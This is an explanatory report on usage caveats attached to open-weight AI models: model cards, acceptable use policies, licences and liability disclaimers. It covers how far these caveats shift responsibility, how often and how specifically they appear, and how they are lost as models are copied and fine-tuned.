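# Usage Caveats on Released AI Models and Who Bears Responsibility in Practice

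## What a usage caveat is and how it could shift responsibility

A usage caveat is any statement that a developer releases with an artificial intelligence (AI) model to describe its limits, restrict its use or refuse liability for it. Caveats range from a few words in the documentation, such as "research only", to pages of licence terms. They matter most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and run on their own machines. A company that runs a model as an online service can monitor how customers use it and cut them off, but a company that has published the weights mostly cannot, and the caveat may be the last thing it tells the people who build with the model.

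If someone then builds a product that the caveat ruled out, and the product hurts a person, the developer can reply that it said not to. How well that reply works depends on the kind of caveat and on what "responsibility" means, since the word covers several things and a party can have one without the others.

### From the developer to the person affected

The upstream developer trains a model and releases it. A public hosting platform such as Hugging Face stores the model's files and displays its documentation. A downstream developer downloads the model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a narrower set of data, or builds it into a product. The deployer is the organisation that uses the finished system in its own work, such as a hospital. The person affected by the system has usually agreed to nothing and may not know that the model exists.

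*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) describes a camera system that detects people at the perimeter of a power plant. The system might begin as published academic research and become a free pretrained model in an open-source library. A systems integrator would then retrain it on site to suit the plant's hardware. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls this kind of arrangement an algorithmic supply chain, in which several actors contribute to the production, deployment, use and functionality of one AI technology.

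Platforms that distribute models can also shape or add caveats, so a model can carry caveats from several companies by the time it reaches a product. Hugging Face influences what developers disclose by supplying a template for model documentation, which it explains in its *Model Card Guidebook*. The chip maker NVIDIA offers OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper on its own page, *whisper-large-v3*. There, NVIDIA notes that it neither owns nor developed the model and adds its own disclaimer that, by downloading, "you assume the risk of any harm caused by any response or output".

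### Six kinds of caveat

Many caveats appear in a model card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its training, performance, intended uses and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the card as a one- to two-page record of a model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. The paper based the card's list of out-of-scope uses on the warning labels on food and toys, and ended its template with a heading for "Caveats and Recommendations".

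A **statement of limits** describes what a model does badly or what its developer did not check. For example, the *MedGemma 1 model card*, which covers a family of open-weight medical models from Google, discloses that Google's safety tests used mainly English prompts. The disclosure does not prohibit any use, but a firm planning a Spanish-language product can see from it that it needs to do its own testing.

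A **statement of intended and out-of-scope uses** lists the tasks a model is and isn't meant for. In its model card for Whisper, reproduced on the documentation site Mintlify, OpenAI recommends the model for transcribing and translating speech. It advises against using the model for high-risk decisions in which inaccuracy would lead to pronounced flaws in the outcome.

An **acceptable use policy** is a developer's list of permitted and forbidden uses, often written as a promise by the user. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* introduces its list of prohibited uses with "You agree you will not use, or allow others to use". Whether a person who downloaded the model has actually agreed to anything often depends on the licence.

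A **licence restriction** makes the right to use the model conditional. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use*, which cover MedGemma, require anyone who passes on the model or a modified version to include the use restrictions and a copy of the agreement, and to seek authorisation from a health regulator where applicable. A behavioural-use licence grants rights on condition that nobody uses the model in listed ways. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* has a similar effect because it requires users to follow a separate acceptable use policy. Some restrictions are unrelated to safety. For example, Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission before using the model.

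A **liability disclaimer** excludes warranties or limits what the supplier will pay for harm. Meta's Llama 3.2 licence provides the model and its outputs "as is", without warranties of any kind. The clause begins "unless required by applicable law", which acknowledges that the law may not let Meta disclaim everything. Such a clause gives builders no information about the model's weaknesses.

An **exclusion of a country or market** withholds the model from people in a given place. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* grants no rights in the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the European Union or to companies with their principal place of business there. End users of finished products are exempt. In its answers to developers, Meta says that someone who lives in the EU and works for a company outside it may use the multimodal models at work,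 but not for private purposes.

The same words can belong to more than one of these kinds. "Not for medical use" is advice in a model card and a condition in a licence. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, where model cards inform, acceptable use policies set norms, and licences create legal obligations. They argue that a card alone cannot allocate responsibility between upstream and downstream actors. This matters in practice because 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models they examined had a card, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy.

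### An invented case, and four senses of responsibility

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight language model with the caveat "research only, not for medical use" on its model card. A small firm reads the card, downloads the model anyway, fine-tunes it on medical questions and answers, and sells the result to the public as a symptom-checking app. A patient describes chest pain. The app advises rest, the patient stays at home, and a treatable heart condition causes permanent damage. The firm provides the app directly to the patient, with no hospital or other separate deployer in between.

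People who ask who is responsible may be asking about moral blame. They may want to know whether the firm acted recklessly, or whether the developer, if it knew that people would ask the model about their health, did enough by writing one line. People can judge this without a court, and blame has effects even without a ruling. An engineer told Widder and Nafus that his company had cancelled a contract with a customer after press reports of the customer's unethical use of his team's software. He attributed this to the damage that a bad public image does to profits.

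A company may also have a regulatory duty to prevent harm. This duty requires it to act before anyone gets hurt, for example by testing a product or applying for authorisation, and a regulator can enforce it even if no patient is harmed. Liability to an injured person arises after the harm and requires compensation. A further question is how contracting parties divide the loss, such as whether a firm that has paid the patient can recover some of the money from the developer whose model gave the bad advice.

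A liability disclaimer bears most directly on that last matter, because the firm took the model under a licence. The patient signed nothing with the developer, so a disclaimer could defeat the firm's claim against the developer without affecting the patient's. Cobbe and colleagues treat accountability as a mechanism in which an actor explains its conduct to a forum that can impose consequences. On that definition, a caveat has to be tested separately in each forum, and success in one is poor evidence of success in another.

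A caveat shifts responsibility if the burden moves from the developer to the firm, whereas the two share responsibility if the firm takes on a duty and the developer keeps one as well. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) favours sharing. It would keep the regulated user of a system primarily responsible, but allocate responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. NVIDIA's Whisper page expresses both ideas, putting the risk of any harm on the person who downloads the model and, further down, describing trustworthy AI as "a shared responsibility".

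Worse, the burden may leave the developer without passing to anyone else. The symptom-checker firm may have no insurance and close soon after the patient sues. Or each party may plausibly blame the other. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which poor record-keeping makes it hard to trace the point of failure, and every participant can redirect blame. *No One to Blame* (2026) likewise counts supply chains and outsourcing between organisations among the conditions that make AI unaccountable. A developer that wants to be rid of the burden has little reason to care whether anyone else takes it on, but the patient may be left without compensation.

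### Five conditions

The claim that a caveat shifts responsibility depends on five conditions, and people who make the claim seldom state them all.

1. **Reach.** The caveat gets to those who build with the model. A warning in the original card does little if the firm downloaded a copy without the card.
2. **Specificity.** A builder can tell from the caveat what to do or avoid.
3. **Choice.** Departing from the caveat is the builder's own decision. It is not something that the upstream developer encouraged or left the builder no way around.
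4. **No further means.** The upstream developer had no other reasonable way to prevent the harm.
5. **Legal effect.** A contract, a court or a regulator gives the caveat consequences.

A caveat can easily be too vague to follow. Chae and colleagues found that the safety sections of model cards often rely on broad disclaimers, such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the developer tested the model or when it failed. A builder can't comply with such a disclaimer because it contains no instruction. Even a carefully drafted restriction can leave people unsure what it covers. In *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, the Hugging Face user ptrdvn quoted Meta's exclusion of the EU from the multimodal Llama 3.3 models and asked Meta whether it covered the text-only model, which was under the same policy.

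Not every sense of responsibility depends on all five. Moral blame, for example, does not depend on legal effect. How two companies divide a loss may depend almost entirely on legal effect, since a court could uphold a disclaimer that gave the builder no usable guidance, provided both companies had accepted it. All five are relevant to a regulatory duty or to liability to the patient, and the applicable law determines how much each counts.

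The symptom-checker case was designed to meet several of the conditions. The firm read the card, the words "not for medical use" are clear enough, and nobody pressured the firm to enter medicine. The case leaves open whether the developer could reasonably have done more and how a court or regulator would treat the line in the card.

### The case for

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer has no usage logs to check and no account to close. Chae and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models, unlike those of closed ones, often lack practical means to monitor, detect or remedy problems in how their models are used. An open-source contributor made the same point to Widder and Nafus: "can't control what people do". If the law required developers to supervise every user, the only safe way to comply would be to stop publishing weights.

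The builder is in a different position, because a general-purpose model's open-ended range of uses narrows with each step towards a product. The engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed saw it this way, and believed that control over a system's effects grows as its possible uses narrow. Some of those closest to the end use exercised such control. A technical lead at a company that makes virtual-reality software for the defence industry said there would always be some "customer qualification" before a sale.

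The symptom-checker firm knows that ill people will read its answers. It can pay doctors to test them, submit the app to a health regulator, or drop the idea. The upstream developer, who has never heard of the firm, can do none of this. A rule that places the burden on the firm therefore assigns it to the party that has the relevant knowledge and the last chance to prevent an injury.

Incentives support the same conclusion, at least for honest caveats. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to publish weaknesses so that users could judge whether a model suited their purpose. If disclosing a weakness gives a developer no protection, and perhaps gives a claimant evidence, the developer has a reason to disclose less.

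### The case against

Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers consistently acknowledged that AI systems could do harm, but they also consistently saw dealing with it as someone else's job, almost always someone outside their own team. Widder and Nafus call this dislocated accountability.

One interviewee had built machine-translation demonstrations from existing components. He declined full responsibility for the framework because he had not built it, assumed that the next engineer would know about bias, and put "the final responsibility" on the client who deployed the service. Another interviewee compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose customer's pipes end up as gun barrels. Widder and Nafus trace this attitude largely to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts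 so that nobody has to understand how anyone else's part works. They suggest that model cards (a contractor wrote one team's first) may appeal to engineers for the same reason: once the declaration is on file, the matter feels settled.

This is a serious problem for the argument, which assumes that when a caveat hands over responsibility, somebody accepts it. In the invented case, the developer can point to the caveat in the card, and the firm can answer that the faulty medical knowledge came with the model. Twenty-seven interviews, with some participants recruited through existing contacts, can't show how common this attitude is or who ends up paying for harm. They do show that people can decline responsibility without acting in bad faith. Widder and Nafus heard the translation engineer's remarks about responsibility as statements of fact, not excuses. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026)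 repeats the diagnosis, noting that actors may take responsibility only for the components under their direct control.

Cobbe and colleagues dispute the premise about knowledge. They describe an "accountability horizon", the point in a supply chain beyond which an actor cannot see, often only a step or two away. The company that produced a model does not know the settings in which others will use it, and those who deploy it often lack information about its specification, training and testing. They conclude that in many cases no actor knows or controls enough about both the model and its use to assess the risks reliably. The symptom-checker firm, for example, knows the use but cannot inspect the training data for outdated medical advice if the developer never published the data. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* adds that some risks arise only from the interaction of components and cannot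 be seen until the system is in use.

Cobbe and colleagues' other objection concerns power. They recall that in the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum observed software vendors claiming strong property rights in their products while denying accountability for them as far as they could, which left what she called a "vacuum". AI companies now do much the same through standard terms that a small customer can accept or refuse but not negotiate. However, a company's description of its own role does not always hold up in court. In European data protection law, AI service companies typically claim to be mere "processors", who act on a customer's instructions and have lighter duties. The EU's Court of Justice has consistently held that the facts outweigh such contractual labels, but someone has to bring a case before a court can decide this.

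Cobbe and colleagues saw a similar danger in the draft of the EU's AI Act, as it stood before legislators added duties for developers of general-purpose models. If a customer used an AI service for a purpose its supplier had not intended, legal responsibility for how the system had been trained and tested could shift to the customer, who would have no means of complying, while the company that trained it would have no obligations.

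Part of this critique fits open-weight models badly. Cobbe and colleagues wrote mainly about hosted services, whose suppliers can change the terms or withdraw the product at will. A firm that holds its own copy of the weights avoids most of these risks. But the upstream developer still decided what data to use, what to test and whether to release at all, and those choices make the "no further means" condition harder to meet. Widder and Nafus urge engineers to ask what they are making easier or harder, rather than whether they have full control. One interviewee's team had removed tools that would have made it too easy to turn a face detector into a system for recognising individuals. Another interviewee preferred to release software only to people who signed up with an email address, so that the company knew who its users were. Neither measure involved supervising anyone. The developer in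 the invented case could have trained its model to decline medical questions. The firm might have undone that training, but only with some effort.

A model card can also be used against the developer who wrote it. The intended readers listed by Mitchell and colleagues include people affected by a model, who might use the card to pursue remedies. Used this way, a caveat such as "not for medical use" is evidence that the developer foresaw medical use.

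What the developer publishes elsewhere matters too. InfoQ (2025) reported that Google does not intend MedGemma for direct clinical use without further validation and adaptation, and according to The Decoder the licence does not permit direct diagnosis or treatment without regulatory approval. On its product page, Google DeepMind describes the same models as adaptable for triage and clinical decision support. These positions are compatible if users adapt the model, validate it and get approval before using it. Still, a start-up that began with the product page could fairly argue that Google had invited it to build a clinical app, and a dispute over the app would depend on whether the start-up's validation was good enough. The invented developer has a much easier case to make, because it said flatly "not for medical use" and advertised nothing to the contrary.

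## How often models carry caveats, and whether developers read them

The firm in the symptom-checker case read the model card and went ahead anyway. A real firm might find no caveat in the card, find one too vague to act on, or never open the card. Researchers have counted caveats many times, mostly on Hugging Face, and have interviewed the people who write them. They know much less about how many builders read the caveats.

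### How many models have a caveat

Almost every widely used open-weight model now has a model card. The survey by Chae and colleagues used Hugging Face's download figures of 11 January 2026 and found cards for 498 of 500 models. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) found them for 993 of the top 1,000.

A card may still contain no caveat. In the sample of 500 models, 85.0% had an explicit licence, 75.2% had safety-specific content, and only about a fifth had an acceptable use policy. The safety figure probably overstates how many models carry warnings, because Chae and colleagues searched for keywords from a risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and a card can contain a keyword without warning anybody. The most common category was information security, with matches for 288 models, compared with 183 for harmful bias.

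The policy figure, by contrast, is too low. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, publishes a usage policy for them on its website, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it, so Chae and colleagues left it out. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, and counting them as having a policy would have nearly doubled the share that did. Leaving the policy out still makes sense if the aim is to measure what reaches developers, because someone who downloads Qwen from Hugging Face would not be told that the policy exists.

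Surveys that look beyond the most popular models find far fewer caveats. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 32,111 model cards on the platform in October 2022, when fewer than half of all models had one. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) covered the 456,545 models ready to use in June 2024, with or without a card. Two smaller studies read cards more closely. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) inspected by hand the cards of 500 sentiment analysis models, which classify text as positive, negative or neutral. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded 100 cards from a mixed set of models.

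| Survey | Models | What the researchers looked for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 with cards, October 2022 | A section on limitations | 17.4% |
| Liang and colleagues | The 100 most downloaded of these | A section on limitations | 39.0% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 ready to use, June 2024 | Documentation of risks by the developer | 2.2% |
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 for sentiment analysis, August 2024 | Any information on bias, risks and limitations | 4% |
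| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 of mixed types, 2025 | At least a mention of bias and fairness | About 60% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded, January 2026 | Safety-specific content | 75.2% |

The two studies that read the cards more closely disagree most sharply about how often cards mention out-of-scope uses, with lines such as "not for medical use." Kadasi and colleagues found no mention in 99% of their cards, while Mamirov and colleagues found one in roughly 60% of theirs.

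Sampling probably explains most of the gap. Kadasi and colleagues drew their 500 models from 1,207 candidates, and the top 100 account for more than 99.99% of the downloads, so the other 400 have hardly any users. About 80% of the cards also lacked details about the model and its training. In the mixed sample, by contrast, over 90% of cards described the model's architecture, which suggests these models had better documentation in general.

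Part of the difference comes from how the studies graded model cards. Mamirov and colleagues graded each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and their 60% appears to include mere mentions. The annotators of the sentiment models compared each card with the elements of Hugging Face's template, but they also had a middle grade, for information that was partial or in the wrong place, so stricter marking is unlikely to account for a gap this large. A start-up that builds on a well-known model has a fair chance of finding some statement about unsuitable uses, but it will probably find none if it picks an obscure fine-tuned version because that version already does the job.

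The older data show a similar divide. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers such as "not intended for production" in 11.6% of limitations sections, or about 2% of all cards. About a third of the 100 most-downloaded models had one. The share of cards with a limitations section was falling at the time, while the share with a training section was rising.

Evidence is mixed on whether popular models, which reach the most users, have better caveats. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, compared 66,909 models and found that the top tenth by downloads had longer cards than the bottom four-fifths. Kadasi and colleagues also found that popular models had fuller documentation. But in the sample of 500 leading models, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a card contained.

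These results are compatible. Chae and colleagues compared popular models only with one another, and a longer card may hold more code examples without holding more warnings. The developer did matter in their sample. Cards from Meta and Google matched many safety keywords, while Qwen cards matched few. A builder who switches from one leading model to another may therefore go from several pages of caveats to almost none, even if the two are equally popular and do the same job.

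### What licences forbid

Licences state caveats as rules. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) groups 77 clauses from seven behavioural-use licences, including Meta's Llama 2 licence, into 22 types. Almost all the licences forbid discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Most have a clause on privacy, but only some restrict medical or military uses.

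Some clauses are much easier for a builder to apply than others. One type forbids unaccredited systems from giving medical advice or making clinical decisions, except in internal research with independent oversight or under the supervision of a medical professional. The symptom-checker firm could tell from this that it had to get its system accredited or have a doctor supervise it. Another type forbids use in connection with any activity that presents a risk of death or bodily harm. Taken literally, this could rule out an app that suggests climbing routes, and a builder can only guess whether the developer meant it to.

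Behavioural-use licences spread quickly at first. The best-known family, the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), grew from 1% of licensed models on Hugging Face in September 2022 to 24.0% (41,700 repositories) in January 2024. Image generators were the most common type of model to carry one, after the developers of Stable Diffusion chose such a licence. But RAIL licences ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences, none of which bans a list of harmful uses. McDuff and colleagues concluded that some of the most popular models were not released under RAIL licences.

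In a follow-up paper, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) put the share at 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models, or roughly 78,000. The number of models under such licences thus seems to have risen while their share halved. The comparison is rough because the two papers may define the category differently.

The researchers also run an online tool that lets developers assemble a licence from 10 compulsory and 15 optional clauses. People used it to create just over 300 licences in 14 months, and the version they chose most often limits a model to research. McDuff and colleagues describe tools for tracking whether people follow such licences as severely lacking, and according to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), licences of this kind are kept at only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application.

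### How specific the caveats are

A disclaimer such as "may generate harmful content" would have given the symptom-checker firm nothing to act on. Suppose the card had instead contained this warning, with figures invented for illustration: "Do not use this model to decide whether a patient needs urgent care. In a test on 400 descriptions of chest pain, it advised rest in 9% of cases where doctors would have called an ambulance." This warning specifies a use, a failure and an error rate. The firm could repeat the test on its own version, and if it went ahead without doing so, it would struggle to claim that it hadn't been warned.

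Mamirov and colleagues found that model cards frequently mentioned limitations, bias and safety evaluation but rarely described them in depth. Builders may also have trouble finding what they need, since usage information appeared under 97 different headings in 100 cards. Chae and colleagues want developers to report what they tested, which failures they saw, and the conditions under which a model's safety training breaks down, such as role-play or a long conversation.

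Caveats about technical limits tend to be more precise than caveats about social harm. Liang and colleagues give the example of a maximum input length of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), which a builder can design around. A typical caveat about social harm warns that a model may have inherited biases from the model it was built on, without naming any. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Model Cards*, showed an existing card to ten experts on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Many of them objected to its description of the training data as "fairly neutral". One called ethical statements of this kind a "cop-out", because a reader learns only that there is some bias somewhere.

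A published error rate may not predict how well a model does on other data. Kadasi and colleagues ran the sentiment models on three public datasets and compared the results with the scores in the models' cards, though about 60% of the models had no score. Of those that did, about 88% did worse than their cards reported. The researchers call this overstatement, but in most cases they didn't know which data the developer had used, and a model can score well on one dataset and badly on another without the developer having overstated anything. On Reddit comments, the average score was 0.41 out of 1, compared with 0.74 in the cards.

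Even a precise caveat describes how the model did on data other than the builder's. The developer of the symptom-checker's base model could publish the 9% figure in good faith, but the firm's patients, who might write in slang or leave out symptoms, could get bad advice far more often. A specific warning is therefore better evidence that the firm knew of the danger than of how large the danger was.

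### Why developers write them this way

*Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 13 developers who had documented generative AI models on open platforms. Most fine-tuned models that others had trained, so many both read and wrote caveats. Several said they could not tell what to warn about. One had earlier built a model that detected empathy in text, and had been able to say what it was for. But he felt that nobody can list the proper uses of a language model, and that naming the improper ones is guesswork. He had asked his company's lawyers, who told him about kinds of misuse he had not thought of.

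Other developers lacked the training to identify their models' limitations. One interviewee had worked on a large model for which an ethics team wrote the documentation's section on bias, risks and limitations, after trying to provoke the model into producing offensive content. The developers wrote every other section themselves. Without such help, he said, people who build models don't know where to start. They can warn that models of this type tend to hallucinate, or invent false statements, but they have no figures for how often it happens.

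Commercial pressure also discourages candour. A developer who had left out detailed limitations asked why anyone would want to share their weaknesses. Another, at a start-up that sells small, efficient models, thought that measuring bias and hallucination was technically possible, but the company was putting efficiency first. Consistent with these accounts, Chakraborti and colleagues found that among 789 models on a public leaderboard, the better performers were less likely to have their risks documented. This is a correlation and doesn't show developers' motives. Across a wider set of 7,902 models, those with any reported evaluation were more likely to have their risks documented, so testing itself doesn't seem to discourage disclosure.

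Fear of liability also affects what developers write. One interviewee's team pasted the same disclaimer into every card to make clear that it wasn't liable for anything, since "we just provide the files". Other developers were reluctant to describe appropriate uses at all, in case doing so made them accountable for misuse. Neither approach gives much help to someone building with the model. Tang and colleagues interpret this as the dislocated accountability that Widder and Nafus described, in which developers pass the job of assessment up the supply chain to whoever trained the base model, or down to whoever uses the result. One participant did no bias testing because he had worked with public datasets and assumed that other people were already examining them.

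In 2022 Hugging Face surveyed a small group about model cards, and respondents agreed that the sections on uses and on limitations and risks were the hardest to write. Hugging Face's *User Studies* reports that the company then built a tool that suggests text for the section on bias, risks and limitations based on the type of model, with a default text if the developer doesn't specify a type. The company also used its templates to generate cards for the 200 most-downloaded models. These steps probably increased the number of cards with a caveat, but text written for a whole type of model can't describe how a particular model fails, which is what a builder most needs to know.

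Thirteen interviews can't establish how common these motives are. The researchers had trouble recruiting, even after approaching the developers of more than 100 models, and people who agree to talk about documentation probably care about it more than most. If so, the typical author of a model card puts in less thought than these 13 did. One of them was franker about what he was doing than most cards are. His documentation tells users who want to know a model's quality to check it again in their own application. This is sound advice that a builder can follow, but it leaves the builder to do all the checking and doesn't say what to look for.

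### Whether anyone reads them

Some interviewees doubted that anyone read their warnings. The developer who had worked with an ethics team never received any feedback on the section about bias and limitations. Another said that people praised the equivalent section in his card but saw no need to evaluate it. A third noticed that users of his model skipped the documentation and asked him questions on the chat platform Discord. These are the developers' impressions, and they would not know about readers who heeded a warning without mentioning it. The impressions may still affect what developers write, since a developer who expects no readers has little reason to spend a day testing.

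Liang and colleagues ran the only experiment so far that comes close to testing whether developers read caveats. They picked 42 fairly popular models that had no card, or one of at most 100 words. One of them, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each model, averaging almost 600 words and taking about 40 minutes. They uploaded 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 the next week. They then compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that kept their poor documentation.

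In the second batch, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for the models with new cards and 2.4% for the others. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but this isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell within the three weeks after both uploads. The second batch had only 16 models, so a few of them may account for much of the increase.

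Even a solid rise in downloads would not show that people read caveats. The new cards also explained what the models were for and how to run them, which may be all that the extra users wanted. Wu and colleagues point out that software makes many downloads automatically, without anyone reading the card. An effective caveat should also sometimes reduce downloads, as it would if the symptom-checker firm read "not for medical use" and looked for another model.

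Interviews give more direct evidence of what engineers look at. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), Jiang, Synovic and colleagues contacted 100 of Hugging Face's most active contributors and interviewed the 12 who replied. The engineers described similar routines. They decide whether an existing model could do the job, pick a candidate, try it on the task (often after fine-tuning), and then deploy it. Almost all of them stressed popularity when choosing, and one treated a large number of downloads as a sign of a good starting point.

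A model's popularity is a weak guide to how well it performs. Kadasi and colleagues found that the more popular sentiment models did only slightly better than the others without fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning mostly removed this advantage. Popularity also doesn't show whether a model suits a particular purpose. For example, a million downloads by people who sort product reviews are no evidence that a model can safely answer patients.

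The 12 engineers evidently consulted documentation, since 11 of them had found it inadequate or inconsistent. They mostly wanted technical information from it: details of the training data, performance figures, hardware requirements and instructions for fine-tuning. Two said that licences should be explicit for industry users. Nine complained that models performed differently from their authors' claims, but only one raised the difficulty of knowing a model's correct application. Intended and out-of-scope uses were not among the attributes that several engineers mentioned.

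None of this shows that engineers ignore caveats. The interviewers asked what helps people reuse a model, which invites answers about data and hardware. The engineers also had a substitute for reading, because they tested candidate models on their own task before choosing one. Such a test could catch a model that is bad at summarising insurance claims, but it would probably miss a rare, dangerous error, such as telling a patient with chest pain to rest, unless someone thought to look for it. A good caveat is useful largely because it prompts people to look. *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (2024) instead draws on discussion threads in the platform's forums, which record the problems users raise but not the warnings they skipped.

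Hugging Face asked eight people, only two of them machine-learning engineers, to rank the sections of a model card by which they would look at first. Bias, risks and limitations came second, but the rankings stayed close to the order in which the survey had listed the sections, so they may partly reflect that order. When the same people said in their own words what they needed to know about a model, they named its task most often, then its training data and how to run it. Apparently only one respondent mentioned bias and limitations.

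Builders without a technical background have a different problem. Analysts increasingly use language models at work, and the founders of a health app may know more about patients than about machine learning. All ten experts whom Crisan and colleagues consulted doubted that a non-expert would understand a standard card or know how to act on it. They also found the card too long to skim easily. One wondered how many people would read so much in advance on the job, since some turn to documentation only after they run into trouble. That is too late for a caveat, because a product can seem to work well for months before it gives a patient bad advice.

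The researchers then tested an interactive card with 20 analysts who used such models without formal training in the field. It had plainer language, built-in warnings and a box for trying out their own sentences, and 18 of the 20 found it easier to read and understand than the standard version. Better design can evidently make a card clearer to people who are looking at it. But these analysts were in a paid one-hour session where the researchers asked them to explore the card, which doesn't happen at a firm with a deadline.

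No published study seems to have measured what share of downstream developers read the caveats on the models they use. A hosting platform could get partial evidence by comparing visits to a model's page with downloads, though automated downloads would blur the result. Chae and colleagues call for controlled experiments on how downstream developers behave, and propose that platforms make people acknowledge safety information before a download. An acknowledgement would prove that the caveat had been on the screen, but people can click a button without reading the text above it.

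The closest comparison that has been measured comes from consumer software. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those who opened it read only a small part.

That figure can't be assumed to hold for AI models. The visitors were shopping for software to use, whereas a downstream developer is choosing a component for a product and may have to answer for the result. Chae and colleagues similarly argue that disclosures that fail with consumers may work better with technically skilled readers. On Hugging Face, the card is also the main text of a model's page, so every visitor sees at least the top of it, while the shoppers had to seek out the licence. The comparison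 suits a model's full licence and acceptable use policy better than its card, because these are long legal texts that often sit on a separate page.

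## Whether caveats survive copying and fine-tuning

Many builders start from someone else's modified copy of a model and never visit the page where the original developer published its caveats. On Hugging Face, the model card and licence label belong to a repository, the folder that holds a model's files. Anyone who uploads a modified model creates a new repository, with a new card or none. The weights contain no caveats apart from any refusals the developer trained into them, so a written caveat survives only if each person who shares a copy includes it.

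### How a caveat gets lost

Suppose a developer publishes a model whose card and licence both rule out medical use. Someone who downloads the weights might fine-tune the model, train an adapter (a small set of extra weights that runs alongside the original), compress the model to fit on a laptop, or merge its weights with those of another model. Duan (2025) put fine-tuned models at 50% of the derivatives on Hugging Face, adapters at 33%, compressed copies at 10% and merges at 4%.

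The same person then uploads the result. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes a field where the uploader can name the base model, but Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* says cards "are not a requirement when publishing models". The uploader also picks the licence label, a line such as "license: mit" at the top of the card.

Finally, a developer builds the modified model into an application, often with a line of code that names the model and downloads its weights automatically. Users see the application's terms and perhaps the licence for its code, but the original model card may be several repositories away.

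### From Google's medical model to an app

Anyone who wants the MedGemma files must log in and accept Google's terms of use on the page that hosts the *MedGemma model card*, so a builder who gets the model from Google has at least had to click past the caveat. The terms define clinical use as any use in diagnosing or treating patients, even in a research study. Under the terms, offering the model to others as a hosted service also counts as distribution, so anyone who does this must pass the restrictions on.

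Unsloth, which makes software for fine-tuning, published its own copy of MedGemma. Featherless.ai, which runs open-weight models for customers, lists this copy as *unsloth/medgemma-4b-it* (2025) and gives the licence only as "other". A careful builder would look up the terms after seeing that label, but would learn nothing about medical use from it.

An account called AiHub4MSRH-Hash then fine-tuned Unsloth's copy on English text. Featherless.ai lists the result, *AiHub4MSRH-Hash/hash-MedGemma-4B-16bit-eng-text-it* (2026), under Apache 2.0, which has no list of banned uses. The service keeps the model loaded, so a developer can call it from an app without visiting the page where Google asks users to agree to its terms.

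If the symptom-checker firm did this, its patients would see only the app. The firm could trace the model back to Google's terms in a few minutes, using the word "MedGemma" in the model's name and the listing's mention of the Unsloth copy. If it relied on the label instead, it would believe it had permission for any use, whether or not the uploader had the right to give it.

Some people who copy a model do pass on a warning. *MedGemma-4B-IT*, a set of compressed copies, comes with a note that the model is for research and development and does not replace professional medical advice. But the note changes the caveat, because it reads like advice to a patient and leaves out authorisation from a regulator, which builders most need to know about. The same model card recommends the model as a base for clinical decision support.

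A caveat missing from a model's licence label can still appear in its documentation, though later copies may omit it. The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model, and released the result under the permissive MIT licence. The label omitted Meta's restrictions, but readers could still learn of them from DeepSeek's documentation, reproduced by Novita AI, which notes that the model was "originally licensed under llama3.1 license". *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B-GGUF*, a compressed copy published by wsdsb111, has a 24-byte card that contains only the MIT label and omits this note.

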